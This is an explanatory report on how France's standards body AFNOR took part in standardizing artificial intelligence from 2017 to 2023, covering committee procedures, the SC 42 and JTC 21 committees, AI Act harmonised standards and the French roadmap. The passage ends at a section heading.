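# AFNOR and the standardization of artificial intelligence, 2017 to 2026

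## What AFNOR does and how a standard gains legal weight

The Association française de normalisation (AFNOR) is France's national standards body. It coordinates the writing of French standards and represents France in the organisations that write European and international ones. AFNOR took up artificial intelligence in 2017 and 2018, when the first international committee on the subject was starting work. That work has mattered more since the European Union adopted the AI Act in 2024, because the Act sets out what certain AI systems must achieve and leaves much of the technical detail to standards.

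A standard is a reference document that gives rules, characteristics or examples of good practice for a product, service, method or organisation. The basic French text on standardization is a government decree, *Décret no 2009-697 du 16 juin 2009 relatif à la normalisation* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2009). Under its first article, all interested parties draw up a standard by consensus. In AI, a standard might define "bias", describe how to measure error rates or list the records a developer should keep.

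Standards are voluntary unless an order signed by the minister for industry and any other minister concerned makes one compulsory. AFNOR must then let anyone read that standard for free on its website. Since a 2021 reform, anyone may also download and print it, according to *Decree aims to improve the efficiency of the French standardisation system* (2021), a notice from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational safety in Europe. The AI Act's standards remain voluntary and gain legal weight through a different mechanism.

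### A public mission and things to sell

AFNOR dates from 1926. Kooperation international, a German information portal, describes it as an association under the French law of 1901 with nearly 2,500 member companies. The state recognised it as being of public utility in 1943, and its entry in the national business register, Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2025), still lists it that way. The entry also classifies its main activity as public administration, an odd category for a private association but one that fits much of AFNOR's work.

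The 2009 decree makes AFNOR responsible for planning the national programme of standards, organising public inquiries on drafts, and approving and publishing the finished standards. A civil servant, the interministerial delegate for standards, supervises AFNOR under the authority of the minister for industry. The delegate can put an item on the agenda of AFNOR's board and has eight working days to oppose a board decision that breaks the law, departs from French standards policy or endangers AFNOR's public mission. Until 2021, AFNOR also had to consult the delegate before approving any standard, and EUROGIP puts the number of approvals at more than 2,000 a year. A reform that year ended this requirement but kept the delegate's power to object.

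The state paid AFNOR 1.7 million euros for this mission in 2025, which covers only part of the activity. AFNOR also sells the standards it publishes, charges many of the organisations that help write them, and owns subsidiaries that sell training and certification. (A certifier checks, for a fee, that a product or service matches a published reference.)

Selling standards is in tension with the duty to spread them, because the price keeps some readers out. The national strategy, *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030* (2026), which AFNOR's steering committee prepared, acknowledges that the economic model depends partly on these sales and says it will inevitably change in the coming years. The Court of Justice of the European Union also weakened the model in March 2024, when its *Public.Resource.Org* judgment found an overriding public interest in disclosing four harmonised standards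 (European standards written to support an EU law).

AFNOR coordinates the writing of standards while a subsidiary sells certificates, so the group may benefit when a new standard creates demand for checks. France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence (2015), warned in *Normalisation/certification* that the subsidiaries could gain an unfair advantage if customers confused their business with the parent's public work. The letters NF make this confusion more likely because they identify a French standard but also serve as a commercial mark for products that match a reference written by AFNOR Certification, sometimes with no approved standard behind it. The regulator described a risk, not a proven abuse, and asked AFNOR to separate the two activities more clearly. The decree already required separate accounts, which help the state trace the money but do little to help customers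 distinguish the commercial mark from the public standard.

### Inside a French standardization committee

Experts in standardization committees (*commissions de normalisation*) write standards and prepare French positions on foreign drafts. France had about 1,200 of these committees in 2017, according to AFNOR figures that the Sénat, the upper house of parliament, published that year in *Où va la normalisation ?*. Specialized bureaux run most of them, in fields such as railways and road vehicles. Where no such bureau exists, AFNOR runs the committee itself, as it does for AI.

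Any interested party may join AFNOR's AI committee. A company in Lyon with 60 employees that makes software to filter and rank job applications, for example, could appoint one of its engineers as its expert, and the engineer would declare which interest the company represents. AFNOR's rulebook, *Règles pour la normalisation française* (2017), assigns categories by a participant's role in the subject at hand. A carmaker counts as a manufacturer in the committee on road vehicles and as a user in the committee on screws, where it takes part as a buyer. In the AI committee, the Lyon company would be a manufacturer, an employer that buys its software would be a user, and a testing laboratory would be an evaluator. Signing the attendance list counts as the declaration, and it is left to the other members to notice a wrong category.

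The body that runs a committee must make its best efforts to balance these interests, but it is not required to succeed, so a committee can still lean towards the organisations with time and money to spare. In 2015 the Autorité de la concurrence found that AFNOR lacked up-to-date membership lists and detailed knowledge of how committees were financed.

Whether the Lyon company pays depends on Article 14 of the 2009 decree. Committee members may have to contribute to the cost of drafting, but the article exempts:

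- consumer and environmental associations that the state has approved as nationally representative;
- representative trade unions;
- companies with fewer than 250 employees, unless they depend for more than 25% on a group with more than 250;
- public educational institutions and public scientific and technological institutions;
- ministries, for the participation of their standards officer and deputy.

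The changes of 2021, as EUROGIP lists them, do not affect these fees. An independent company of 60 people therefore joins free of charge, while a bank or a large software group can expect to pay. Going by the wording of the article, a digital-rights association that is not approved as a consumer or environmental body can also expect to pay. Even when exempt from fees, a small company still has to supply its own staff time, which is the larger burden. In a brochure for prospective members, AFNOR puts the average effort behind a standard at one person for one day a month over 18 months.

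Suppose a European draft on data quality reaches the committee. The secretary circulates it for comment. The Lyon company objects to a test that needs information about applicants' ethnic origin, which French employers seldom hold. A trade union wants to keep the test because discrimination is hard to find without it. The chair looks for wording that both can accept, perhaps a second method for cases where the data are missing. Consensus here means that no important interest maintains its opposition on a point of substance, so the vote need not be unanimous. The minutes record the position, and the secretary must ensure that France votes before the deadline.

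Two levels sit above the committee. Eleven strategic committees currently set priorities for broad sectors. Above them, a steering committee known as the CCPN decides national strategy and arbitrates disputes. It also formally decides the positions France takes abroad, although the committees below provide the technical content. When the Sénat described the CCPN in 2017, companies and standardization bureaux together held half of its seats, so business had a strong say at the top as well as in the drafting.

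The engineer from Lyon could take the French view abroad as an expert or as a delegate. Experts help draft the text in a working group. The French committee appoints them, and an expert who leaves the committee loses the seat in the working group. Under the rules of the international organisations, experts speak in a personal capacity, so they can change position during a meeting if persuaded. Delegates, who attend the meetings where national members take decisions, have less freedom to change position. The French committee chooses them for one meeting at a time and records their names, their leader and their mandate in its minutes. Under the *Règles pour la normalisation française*, they receive support that includes a paper setting out the French position and "lobbying" (the rulebook's word) through the network of other national bodies.

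### Three levels, three ways of counting

AFNOR approves a French standard after a public inquiry of at least 15 days, during which anyone can read the draft for free and comment on it. CEN and, for electrical technology, CENELEC work at the European level, and ISO and IEC are their international counterparts. For AI, CEN and CENELEC work through a joint committee called JTC 21, and ISO and IEC through one called SC 42.

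The members of all four organisations are national bodies or committees. Regulation 1025/2012 of the European Union (2012) contrasts this national representation with direct participation at ETSI, the European telecommunications institute. Companies cannot vote at CEN or ISO and have to persuade a national committee first, so AFNOR's procedure matters even to a firm that may not think of itself as dealing in French standards.

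ISO and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC count votes differently, according to the 2017 rules set out by the Sénat. At ISO, every full member has one vote, and a draft passes if two thirds of the votes cast are in favour and no more than a quarter of the total are against. France's vote there counts the same as a small country's, and its influence comes from the posts it holds. It ranks fourth in the world for the number of committee secretariats, according to the *Stratégie française de normalisation 2025-2030*. CEN and CENELEC weight votes by population. For harmonised standards, they divide votes among EU countries as the Lisbon Treaty does among governments in the Council. France gains from both rules because it has the second-largest population in the Union.

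Still, contested votes are rare. Harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC passed with more than 95% of the votes on average. Senator Jean Bizet and a group of colleagues doubted that this showed real agreement, because they said some countries voted yes on principle without having taken part in the drafting. They proposed counting only the votes of countries that had followed the negotiation. If they were right about the automatic votes, a French objection has its best chance while the working group is still drafting the standard.

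Losing a vote also matters more in Europe than at ISO. AFNOR can ignore an ISO standard that France opposes, but it must publish every European standard as a French one, even if France voted against it, and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.

An international text can gain this European force through the Vienna Agreement, which ISO and CEN concluded in 1991 to avoid duplicating work. (IEC and CENELEC have a similar arrangement, the Frankfurt Agreement.) CEN can put a finished ISO standard to a vote of its own members, or the two organisations can agree at the start which of them will lead the drafting and then hold parallel votes on the same text. A standard that both approve carries the prefix EN ISO, which becomes NF EN ISO when AFNOR publishes it.

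Under the agreement, ideas that French experts place in an international standard may become part of a European one, but so may ideas from American or Chinese experts, who have no vote at CEN. The transfer is never automatic, and European members can refuse a text, amend it or write their own. They have good reason to look closely when an EU law is involved, because a text written for the world market may not address the risks that the law names.

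### From legal requirement to presumption of conformity

Since 1985 much of EU product law has followed a method called the New Approach. The law sets out the results that products must achieve. The European Commission then issues a standardization request to the European standards organisations for standards on listed subjects, and national experts write them through the committees described above. The Commission assesses the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, a product that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.

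The Lyon company falls under this method because the AI Act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The Act's requirements for such systems include rules on risk management, data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The company must train its software on data that is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and look for biases that could lead to discrimination. An engineer will still want to know which groups of applicants to compare, how many files are enough, and how large a gap in results calls for a correction.

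Suppose CEN and CENELEC have published a standard that answers those questions and the Commission has cited it. (No such standard existed when the Act came into force in August 2024.) The company buys the document, runs the tests and keeps the results in its technical documentation. It then carries out the conformity assessment itself, because the Act provides for internal control for recruitment tools. It needs no certificate from AFNOR's subsidiary or anyone else. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, affixes the CE marking, registers the system in an EU database and can start selling it.

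If a market surveillance authority later questions the training data, the company can produce the standard and its test records. The authority must then presume that the data meet the requirement unless it has evidence that they do not. This presumption covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, so a standard on data quality does not protect a company whose human oversight is weak. A company that applied only part of the standard benefits from the presumption only for the requirements which that part covers.

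The company may also ignore the standard. The legal requirements and the internal control procedure stay the same, but its technical documentation must describe in detail the solutions it chose to meet each requirement. It must also be ready to justify its choice of groups, sample and threshold from first principles. It risks a fine if the data breach the Act, but not for leaving the standard aside. A firm with an unusual technique may find the extra work worthwhile. For most companies of 60 people, buying the standard will be cheaper than preparing their own justification.

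Other parts of the Act give companies less choice. A maker of biometric identification systems that does not apply the harmonised standards in full must use an outside assessor, called a notified body. If the Commission finds that standards are missing or inadequate, it can adopt its own common specifications, which companies must either follow or match with a solution at least as good.

An international standard that the Commission has not cited gives no presumption of conformity, even if every national body at ISO voted for it. The Lyon company could still use one to organise its work and to support its explanations to an authority.

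## First work on AI, 2017 to early 2021

AFNOR's first work on AI was on international standards, when the European Union had no AI law that could give them legal weight. ISO and IEC write information technology standards through a joint committee, JTC 1. At a meeting in Vladivostok in 2017, JTC 1 created a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, and appointed Wael William Diab of the United States as chair, according to a history of the subcommittee by ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024). SC 42 was to lead JTC 1's work on AI and advise other ISO and IEC committees whose products were starting to use AI.

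### SC 42 and its first French editor

The management boards of ISO and IEC reviewed the plan in November 2017, and SC 42 started with "societal concerns" excluded from its programme. At their first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, delegates argued that the term was very broad and covered matters both inside and outside JTC 1's field, and they asked ISO's board to lift the exclusion. By October 2018, SC 42 was assigning societal concerns to its groups on trustworthiness and use cases. This mattered to France, whose experts soon wanted to work on ethics.

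The Beijing meeting set up a working group on basic concepts and three study groups, on computing methods, trustworthiness and use cases. France led none of these groups, whose leaders came from Canada, China, Ireland and Japan. By January 2019, AFNOR was one of 22 participating members listed in a presentation by Diab (2019).

At its second meeting, in Sunnyvale, California, in October 2018, SC 42 confirmed a French expert, Arnault Ioualalen, as editor of a report on the robustness of neural networks, meaning how well they keep working when their inputs change. For example, a network that reads road signs may fail when a sign is dirty or when someone has altered a few pixels of the image. The report was an overview of ways to assess robustness and set no requirements. SC 42 first planned to publish it in August 2019, but it came out in 2021.

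Ioualalen also edited a second part, on formal methods, which use mathematics to prove that a network's answer stays within set limits for every input in a given range, whereas ordinary tests can only try a sample. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records that Ioualalen was still an editor in October 2024, by then of a third part, on statistical methods. An editor has to work in comments from every country and cannot simply write down a national position, but Ioualalen's editing is still the early French contribution that is easiest to trace to a published text.

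### The French committee and its chair

Public documents do not give a founding date for the French AI committee or list its first members. The earliest known document to name it is a set of slides from October 2019 by its chair, Patrick Bezombes. Some French group must have followed the subject before then, since AFNOR had already joined SC 42 and a French expert was editing one of its reports. That group may have been the same committee or an older one on information technology.

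Bezombes was an engineer trained in automation and robotics and a retired general officer. He had written the French military doctrine for the use of AI and had pushed for an ethics committee in the armed forces. By 2019 he was a consultant advising the French administration on AI. He also led the French delegation to SC 42, chaired a French working group on ethics and co-led a European group on AI standards. The fact that one person held so many posts suggests that France had few people available for the work.

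Bezombes counted better involvement of industry, universities and the administration among his achievements. He was also preparing a national strategy for AI standards, meant to strengthen the French contribution to the EU's work, and called it "a work still in progress and never ending".

### Autonomy, oversight and a functional view

Much of what Bezombes brought to SC 42 concerned vocabulary, which was far from settled. The working group on basic concepts had five definitions of artificial intelligence until April 2019, when it replaced them with a single one.

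Bezombes contributed definitions of autonomy and automation, which people often treat as the same thing. The Lyon company's software for ranking job applications is automated if it applies criteria that a recruiter has fixed, even when nobody watches each step. ISO/IEC 22989, the vocabulary standard that SC 42 published in 2022, defines an autonomous system more narrowly, as one that can change its goal or its intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. It is unclear how much of that wording comes from Bezombes, because many countries commented on the drafts.

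He also listed a "functional view of AI". Such a view describes a system by what it does. The system takes in data, processes them and produces a result, such as a prediction or a recommendation, that a person or another machine can act on. This description fits both handwritten rules and neural networks, so it stays valid when the technique changes. It is less useful for testing, because two systems with the same function can fail in quite different ways.

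The work on oversight took place in a joint group with JTC 1's subcommittee on the governance of information technology. That group wrote ISO/IEC 38507, published in 2022, which gives organisations' governing bodies, such as company boards, guidance on AI, according to *Technologies de l'Information*, a catalogue page from Senegal's standards body, ASN. Bezombes supplied a definition and concept of oversight and was still working on "delegation", "controllability", and the difference between automated and autonomous decisions.

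These terms describe different parts of a problem that an employer using the Lyon software would face. The employer delegates the first sorting of applications to the software. The software is controllable if a recruiter can stop it or reverse a rejection. Oversight also requires a person with the information to notice a bad rejection and the authority to act on it. An army faces similar choices in deciding what a commander may delegate to a machine, which may explain why a former general took up the subject.

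SC 42 returned to controllability in 2021, when it prepared a vote on a separate project. The resulting specification came out in 2024 with an editor from China. France had helped raise the subject early, but it was not in charge of the later text.

### The draft on the governance of ethics

The most ambitious item on the list was a French draft standard on the "governance of ethics for organisations". Bezombes was the editor of, and main contributor to, its first version, which defined "operationalised ethics". He expected France to propose it as an international standard within about a month.

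*Normes techniques et éthique de l’IA*, a later conference presentation (2023), distinguishes measurement standards from governance standards. Measurement standards give definitions, metrics and test procedures for the AI product itself. A performance standard adds a minimum score to a measurement standard. Governance standards deal with management and good practice over the product's life. For recruitment software, a measurement standard could specify how to compare rejection rates between men and women, and a governance standard could require the company to name someone who reviews the comparison, hears complaints and can withdraw the product. Going by its title, the French draft was for a governance standard, and "operationalised ethics" presumably meant turning principles into duties and procedures of this sort.

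A governance standard is easier to agree on because it does not need a technical definition of fairness, but a company can follow every procedure in it and still sell a biased product.

The draft seems to have gone no further under that name. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists no French project on the governance of ethics among the new work from SC 42's meetings in 2020 and 2021. SC 42 had already started its own overview of ethical and societal concerns in April 2019, with a Swedish editor. In October 2020 it approved a project for a standard on AI management systems, which partly overlapped with the draft. France may have offered the draft to another committee or used its ideas in these projects, but no public record shows either.

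AFNOR's director general, Olivier Peyrat, made a broader version of the same case in March 2019. He wrote, with Jean-François Legendre of AFNOR's strategic committee for digital technology, that people must be able to trust the algorithms they use, notably in AI. They expected new standards to build social principles into products from the design stage, and named reliability, transparency, traceability and ethically acceptable behaviour by machines as the main questions. They also hoped standards would spread a European view of good practice worldwide and keep dominant companies from quietly taking control of key data.

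The article devoted only a few lines to AI, alongside blockchain, connected objects and digital models of buildings. It did not call for minimum error rates or any other threshold for products. French interest in trustworthy AI was already clear in 2019, but most of the technical requirements were still to come.

### A meeting in Versailles, and the cost of travel

France was due to host SC 42 in the week of 6 April 2020. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 calendar listed the location as Paris, but Bezombes, who was organising the meeting, named Versailles. The pandemic forced the meeting online. JTC 1 then scheduled France to host in October 2020, and later in April 2021, but both meetings also took place online.

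SC 42 finally met in Versailles on 7–11 October 2024. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Intermediate Draft Agenda* (2024) lists the venue as a site of Inria, the French research institute for digital science. Delegates there approved a new report on data profiles for machine learning, and France, the host country, was the only one to object, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42.

SC 42 had met in Beijing, Sunnyvale, Dublin and Tokyo within 18 months. A meeting in France would have saved French experts the fare. AFNOR's fee exemptions do not cover flights and hotels, and Bezombes described paying for these as a continuous struggle. He wrote that organisations saw standardization as slow, uncertain and demanding in both money and people.

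He had a grant from StandICT, an EU-funded programme that supports European experts in standardization. "Without StandICT, I simply wouldn't have done it," he wrote, though some warmth is to be expected because he was addressing the programme that had paid him. It is still striking that the chair of the French committee, who also led the national delegation, relied on European money to participate. A small company with no grant and no large travel budget would have found it even harder to take part.

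Online meetings removed travel costs from 2020 to 2022, but the work still took time. Experts have continued to need support since then. StandICT.eu lists Bezombes among the experts in a later round of the programme. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *StandICT Open Call 2*, which closed in April 2026, offered money to experts and to organisations that host international meetings, with an emphasis on AI.

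### The European Focus Group

CEN and CENELEC set up a Focus Group on AI in December 2018, according to the European Commission. The group started work in 2019, with Bezombes as one of its two leaders. Focus groups study what standards a field needs but do not write them. This group responded to the Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, which had suggested binding requirements for high-risk uses. It delivered its final report, a road map for European AI standards, in September 2020.

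CEN and CENELEC were preparing a permanent committee when Bezombes spoke at a conference with the EU's cybersecurity agency in February 2021. In his slides, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2021), he expected the committee to endorse most SC 42 standards as the basis of European ones. Europe might write its own standards on safety, ethics and sovereignty, and perhaps on security, which he followed with a question mark. Someone also had to compare existing international standards with EU policy to find gaps, and limit overlap between the many groups that had begun to write AI standards. A permanent committee could do this continuously and draft the missing standards.

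The plan suited France in one respect, because French experts had already worked in SC 42 and could use the results in Europe. It also assumed that texts written for the world market would mostly fit a European law whose contents nobody yet knew.

Bezombes acknowledged that much remained unsolved. Explainability, the ability to give understandable reasons for a system's output, still needed research. He asked how anyone could specify and assess fairness, and noted that regions differ. Safety was hard to test in systems that work in open surroundings, such as a vehicle on public roads. No laboratory can reproduce every situation, so testers will use simulation, but someone must then check that the simulated vehicle and road are close enough to the real ones.

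He expected certification to be central to the coming European rules and wanted highly competent European bodies to carry it out. The AI Act followed this only in part, since it lets some companies, including makers of recruitment software, assess their own products.

### Digital territory

Bezombes went furthest beyond SC 42's programme when he discussed sovereignty. At the February 2021 conference, he suggested that demands for digital sovereignty could lead to new standards on digital identity, ownership, law enforcement, jurisdiction and territory. He wanted to tackle the subject at European level "to avoid national bias".

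AFNOR published *Digital Territoriality*, a French paper on digital sovereignty, on 30 March 2021, according to the page *Patrick Bezombes* on the French AI news site ActuIA. The French AI committee wrote it with the cybersecurity committee, chaired by François Zamora. ActuIA reported that the two committees started from the idea that sovereignty needs a territory and asked what the territory of a digital sovereign would be. The question arises, for example, when a French hospital keeps its records on an American company's servers in another EU country. The location of the servers, the nationality of their owner and the place where the patients live each point to a different authority.

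The committees called the paper an "exploratory concept", meant to help organisations consider sovereignty when managing digital risks and to contribute to a doctrine of cyber defence. It was not a standard, and nobody could have tested an AI system against it. Its stated aims included French digital sovereignty and strategic autonomy, which were in tension with Bezombes's February warning about national bias. The paper could still have served as a first contribution to a European discussion, but only if other countries accepted its starting point.

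## The AI Act proposal and the French roadmap, 2021 to 2023

On 21 April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act. Until then, French experts had been writing international guidance that companies were free to ignore. Their work could now become part of harmonised standards that give a presumption of conformity, and the French state was ready to pay for some of it.

### A mandate for critical systems

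The money came from a Grand Défi ("grand challenge"), a type of programme through which the French government backs breakthrough innovation in fields it considers strategic. The Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, an office under the prime minister, ran this one, which was meant to make AI systems secure, reliable and certifiable.

AFNOR received its mandate in May 2021, the month after the proposal, according to *IA*, a presentation by AFNOR's regional office in Marseille (Fauroux, 2025). In ActuIA's translation, AFNOR had to "create the normative environment of trust" for the tools and processes used to certify "critical systems based on artificial intelligence". The state committed 1.2 million euros to this work. *Plateforme de normalisation de l'IA*, a report by Hub France IA, an association of French AI companies and users, lists three tasks: writing a national strategy, gaining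 influence for standards "of interest to France", and bringing small companies and researchers into the drafting.

Research received far more money. Confiance.ai, a research programme under the same Grand Défi, had 45 million euros in funding over four years, according to ActuIA's *Confiance.ai*. InCyber's *Trustworthy AI from certification to standardization* lists Airbus, Renault, Safran and Thales among the programme's members. The consortium would develop methods for trustworthy AI, and AFNOR would handle the standards. For example, if Confiance.ai engineers found a good way to test whether a vision system works in fog, the French AI committee could propose it as a standard, and laboratories outside the consortium could then use the same test. This arrangement also gave large manufacturers a good chance of having their own methods adopted as standards.

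The mandate's term "critical" differs in meaning from the Act's "high-risk". Engineers usually call a system critical when its failure can kill people or destroy equipment, and Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs, gave autonomous cars, aeronautics and space as examples. The Act's high-risk category also includes recruitment and credit scoring, so the Lyon company was a borderline case under the French state's mandate to AFNOR. Confiance.ai had started in January 2021, three months before the Act was proposed, so French interest in certifying industrial systems did not come from the Act.

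### The consultation and the six axes

AFNOR consulted French companies and institutions in the summer of 2021, and 260 "players" took part. It is unclear whether these were people or organisations. France Digitale, an association of start-ups and investors, counted 502 AI start-ups in the country that year, so the consultation can only have reached part of the field.

AFNOR's roadmap appeared in spring 2022, about a year after the AI Act proposal. ActuIA reported the publication on 25 April 2022, and InCyber also gives April. Hub France IA gives March 2021, which cannot be right because AFNOR received its mandate in May and drew on the summer's answers. That date may be a slip for March 2022.

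It has six axes:

1. Standards on trust, covering security, safety, explainability, robustness, transparency and fairness.
2. Standards on the governance and management of AI, based on risk analysis.
3. Standards on human oversight and on reporting incidents.
4. Standards on the skills of certification bodies.
5. Standards for certain digital tools, mainly simulation.
6. Easier access to standards and easier use of them.

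The first axis is the most demanding because each characteristic needs a definition, a description, technical requirements, and metrics with matching checks. For the Lyon software, robustness might mean that an applicant's rank does not change when the same CV arrives in another file format. The metric could be the share of applicants whose rank changes, and the check could be a test on a few thousand duplicated files. French work in 2019 had dealt mostly with definitions.

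For the second axis, AFNOR looked to two international projects, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management. It hoped they would be adopted as widely as ISO 9001, the quality management standard, and become harmonised standards in Europe. Under the third axis, a person could take over when a system leaves its normal operating range. After an accident, auditors would examine both the product and the standards behind it, in case the standards were at fault.

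Simulation is on the list because it makes tests repeatable. A tester can send a simulated car through the same junction a thousand times and change only the light. The roadmap also called for standards for approving the simulations themselves.

### JTC 21 and the French presidency

CEN and CENELEC announced JTC 21, the European committee that would write the standards, on 3 March 2021, seven weeks before the Commission published its proposal. According to CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC launched a new Joint TC on Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the committee was based on the organisations' response to the Commission's white paper and on the German roadmap for AI standards. Germany's roadmap was thus already shaping European work a year before France published its own.

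The Danish standards body took the secretariat, and JTC 21 started work on 1 June 2021, according to the European Commission. France obtained the vice-chair post for Patrick Bezombes, the chair of its AI committee. The post carries no extra vote, but it put him close to decisions about which texts JTC 21 would adopt and which it would write itself.

Those decisions were made under time pressure. CEN-CENELEC's *Business Plan for JTC 21* (2022) puts the normal time for a European standard at three to five years, but the Act's provisional timetable required the standards by the end of 2024. Adopting international standards was the obvious way to save time. *European standardization in support of the European Artificial Intelligence regulation* (Bezombes, 2022) sets out the general principle of using ISO and IEC standards as far as they fit the requirements. It lists 11 standards that JTC 21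 was considering for harmonisation. Nine were international. The other two, a catalogue of AI risks and a common description of what makes AI trustworthy, were European projects. Caroline de Condé, who managed the Grand Défi project at AFNOR, told InCyber that France was behind both. France had therefore concentrated on the small part of the programme that Europe planned to write itself.

France's presidency of the Council of the EU, from January to June 2022, also gave AFNOR a political opportunity. The French foreign ministry gave its presidency label to three standardization topics, including AI. *The European Standardization Community supports the French Presidency*, a joint statement by CEN-CENELEC and AFNOR (misdated 2021), quotes Olivier Peyrat, AFNOR's director general and a vice-president of CEN. He wanted the Union to have more influence on standards for health, industry and AI,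 and to take its "technological know-how and societal values" to the international stage.

On 10 March 2022, AFNOR hosted a conference on European leadership in AI with Confiance.ai and BDVA, a European association for data and AI. CEN-CENELEC's *CEN and CENELEC participated to an International Conference* describes a round table with the head of the Commission's standards policy unit, France Digitale, the cloud project Gaia-X and the data-exchange company Dawex. The speakers agreed that standards help people trust AI and that start-ups should join the work early. The account mentions no decision or disagreement. The conference gave AFNOR access to the Commission ten weeks before it issued its first draft of the standardization request.

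### The Commission's ten subjects

That first draft is dated 20 May 2022, according to CEN-CENELEC's *ETUC's position on the draft standardization request*, which presents the European trade union confederation's comments. The Commission adopted the final request on 22 May 2023, as iTeh Standards' *M/593* confirms. (Hub France IA incorrectly gives April 2023.) The deadline changed while the Commission was drafting the request. Bezombes was working towards 31 October 2024. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Standardisation Organisations* (December 2022) gave 31 January 2025, and a timeline from the Council of the European Union puts the deadline in the adopted request at April 2025.

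The ten subjects stayed the same between versions. The European Commission later replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which kept the list.

The December draft called for standards with "objectively verifiable criteria" and methods that companies can apply, as far as the state of the art allows. A standard that only required a company to appoint someone responsible would not have met this request. International standards could serve as a basis if CEN and CENELEC adapted them to EU law.

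Shrishak (2023), writing for the Irish Council for Civil Liberties in *ICCL recommendations in European Commission's AI standardisation request*, had criticised the Act's reliance on accuracy. If 5 of 100 applicants are suitable for a job and the software rejects all 100, it is right about 95 of them. Its statistical accuracy is therefore 95%, but it has failed completely at its task. The adopted request defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task for which its makers designed it, and treats statistical accuracy as one possible metric among several.

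The table compares the ten subjects with the roadmap and with the French work on record for 2019.

| Commission's subject | Closest part of the French roadmap | French work in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Axis 2 | None on record |
| Quality and governance of data | Weak match: axis 2 treats poor data as a risk | None on record |
| Record-keeping through logs | Weak match: incident reports in axis 3 | Traceability, as a principle only |
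| Transparency and information for users | Axis 1 | Transparency, as a principle only |
| Human oversight | Axis 3 | Definitions of oversight and autonomy; work on controllability |
| Accuracy | Weak match: metrics in axis 1 | None on record |
| Robustness | Axis 1 | Report on the robustness of neural networks |
| Cybersecurity | Axis 1, under security | None on record |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | Axes 2 and 3 | Partial match: draft on the governance of ethics |
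| Conformity assessment | Axis 4 | None on record |
| No counterpart | Axis 5, simulation tools | None on record |
| No counterpart | Axis 6, access to standards | None on record |

Seven of the ten subjects have a clear match in the roadmap, but that does not mean AFNOR was the source of the Commission's list. Although the roadmap appeared before the first draft of the request, the Commission took its subjects from requirements set out in the April 2021 proposal, before AFNOR held its consultation. AFNOR and the Commission could also both draw on a European expert group's ethics guidelines, which had already listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI.

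The 2019 column better shows what France wanted before the AI Act was proposed. Bezombes and other French experts were already doing technical work on human oversight and robustness, while transparency and traceability were only general aims. The column is based on a handful of documents, so some topics may be missing only because those documents don't mention them. Even so, the French programme was much broader in 2022 than in 2019, and most of the topics it had added were in the proposed Act.

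Simulation does not fit this explanation. The Commission's list has no item for it, and it is most useful to makers of cars and aircraft, the sort of company that belonged to Confiance.ai. The list also has no separate items for explainability and fairness, although the French roadmap named both as priorities. Anyone who wanted requirements on them would have to include them in standards on transparency, data or risk.

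### Workshops with companies

The other French axis without a European counterpart was easier access to standards, which mattered to small companies. France Digitale partnered with AFNOR and the investment office to bring start-ups into the standards committees, which had included very few of them, according to ActuIA. Maya Noël, the association's managing director, expected the new rules to make some AI projects more expensive and warned against underestimating the burden on the smallest companies.

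AFNOR and Hub France IA then held a series of online workshops, with France Digitale's support. Two introductory sessions in June and July 2022 had a total attendance of 112. A 16-month project began in October, and its launch meeting and eight themed sessions had a total attendance of 251 by April 2023. The themes included risk, ethics, the legal framework and the environmental impact of AI. Hub France IA sent the invitations and AFNOR ran the video calls. Participants wrote their comments on a shared board, anonymously if they wished.

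These totals count attendances, so someone who came to five sessions counts five times. The number of different people could be anywhere between 73, the size of the largest session, and 363.

The organisers rated the "maturity" of two groups, users and suppliers of AI, as low, medium or high:

| Theme | Users | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Training and responsibility | Low | Medium |
| Bias | Low | High |
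| Regulation and data governance | Medium | Medium |
| Explainability and transparency | Medium | Not rated |
| Environmental impact | Not rated | Low |

Hub France IA does not explain what separates one grade from the next, and the grades are based on discussion, not on tests of what anyone knew. The suppliers' high mark on bias deserves particular caution, because their awareness of the problem would not help an applicant whom the Lyon software had wrongly rejected. Suppliers said their teams knew the problem well because bias also harms a model's performance. They also said it was sometimes hard to correct a system when the data represented a situation poorly, and that clients could supply too little data.

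Suppliers found the draft Act hard to read without legal training and feared enormous compliance costs. They expected to need standards to show that they complied, and they objected to the cost of buying and implementing them. Small companies had trouble finding out which standards applied to them. Participants also worried about overlaps between general AI standards, sector standards and data protection law.

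AFNOR sells standards, so a complaint about their price in a report on its own workshops is fairly credible. The recommendations cover guides, training, a catalogue of risks and clear criteria for trust, but not cheaper or free standards. France was already promoting the catalogue and a common description of trustworthy AI in JTC 21 before the themed workshops began, so it is hard to tell whether the participants changed AFNOR's priorities or confirmed them. The measure announced under the roadmap's sixth axis was a consultation platform, not a price cut.

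Some of the fear about cost may have come from a misunderstanding. Hub France IA says that an outside notified body must examine all high-risk systems, but the Act as adopted does not require this for recruitment software, for example.

Participation was voluntary, and the first participants came from Hub France IA's own conferences. The workshops can show that certain problems exist and how companies describe them, which helps a committee choose what to explain or simplify, but not what share of French companies finds standards too expensive. Companies that had never heard of AFNOR were probably missing, so even the low marks for users may be too high. Most of the discussions took place before the European Parliament adopted its position on the Act in June 2023.

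### Two industry bodies

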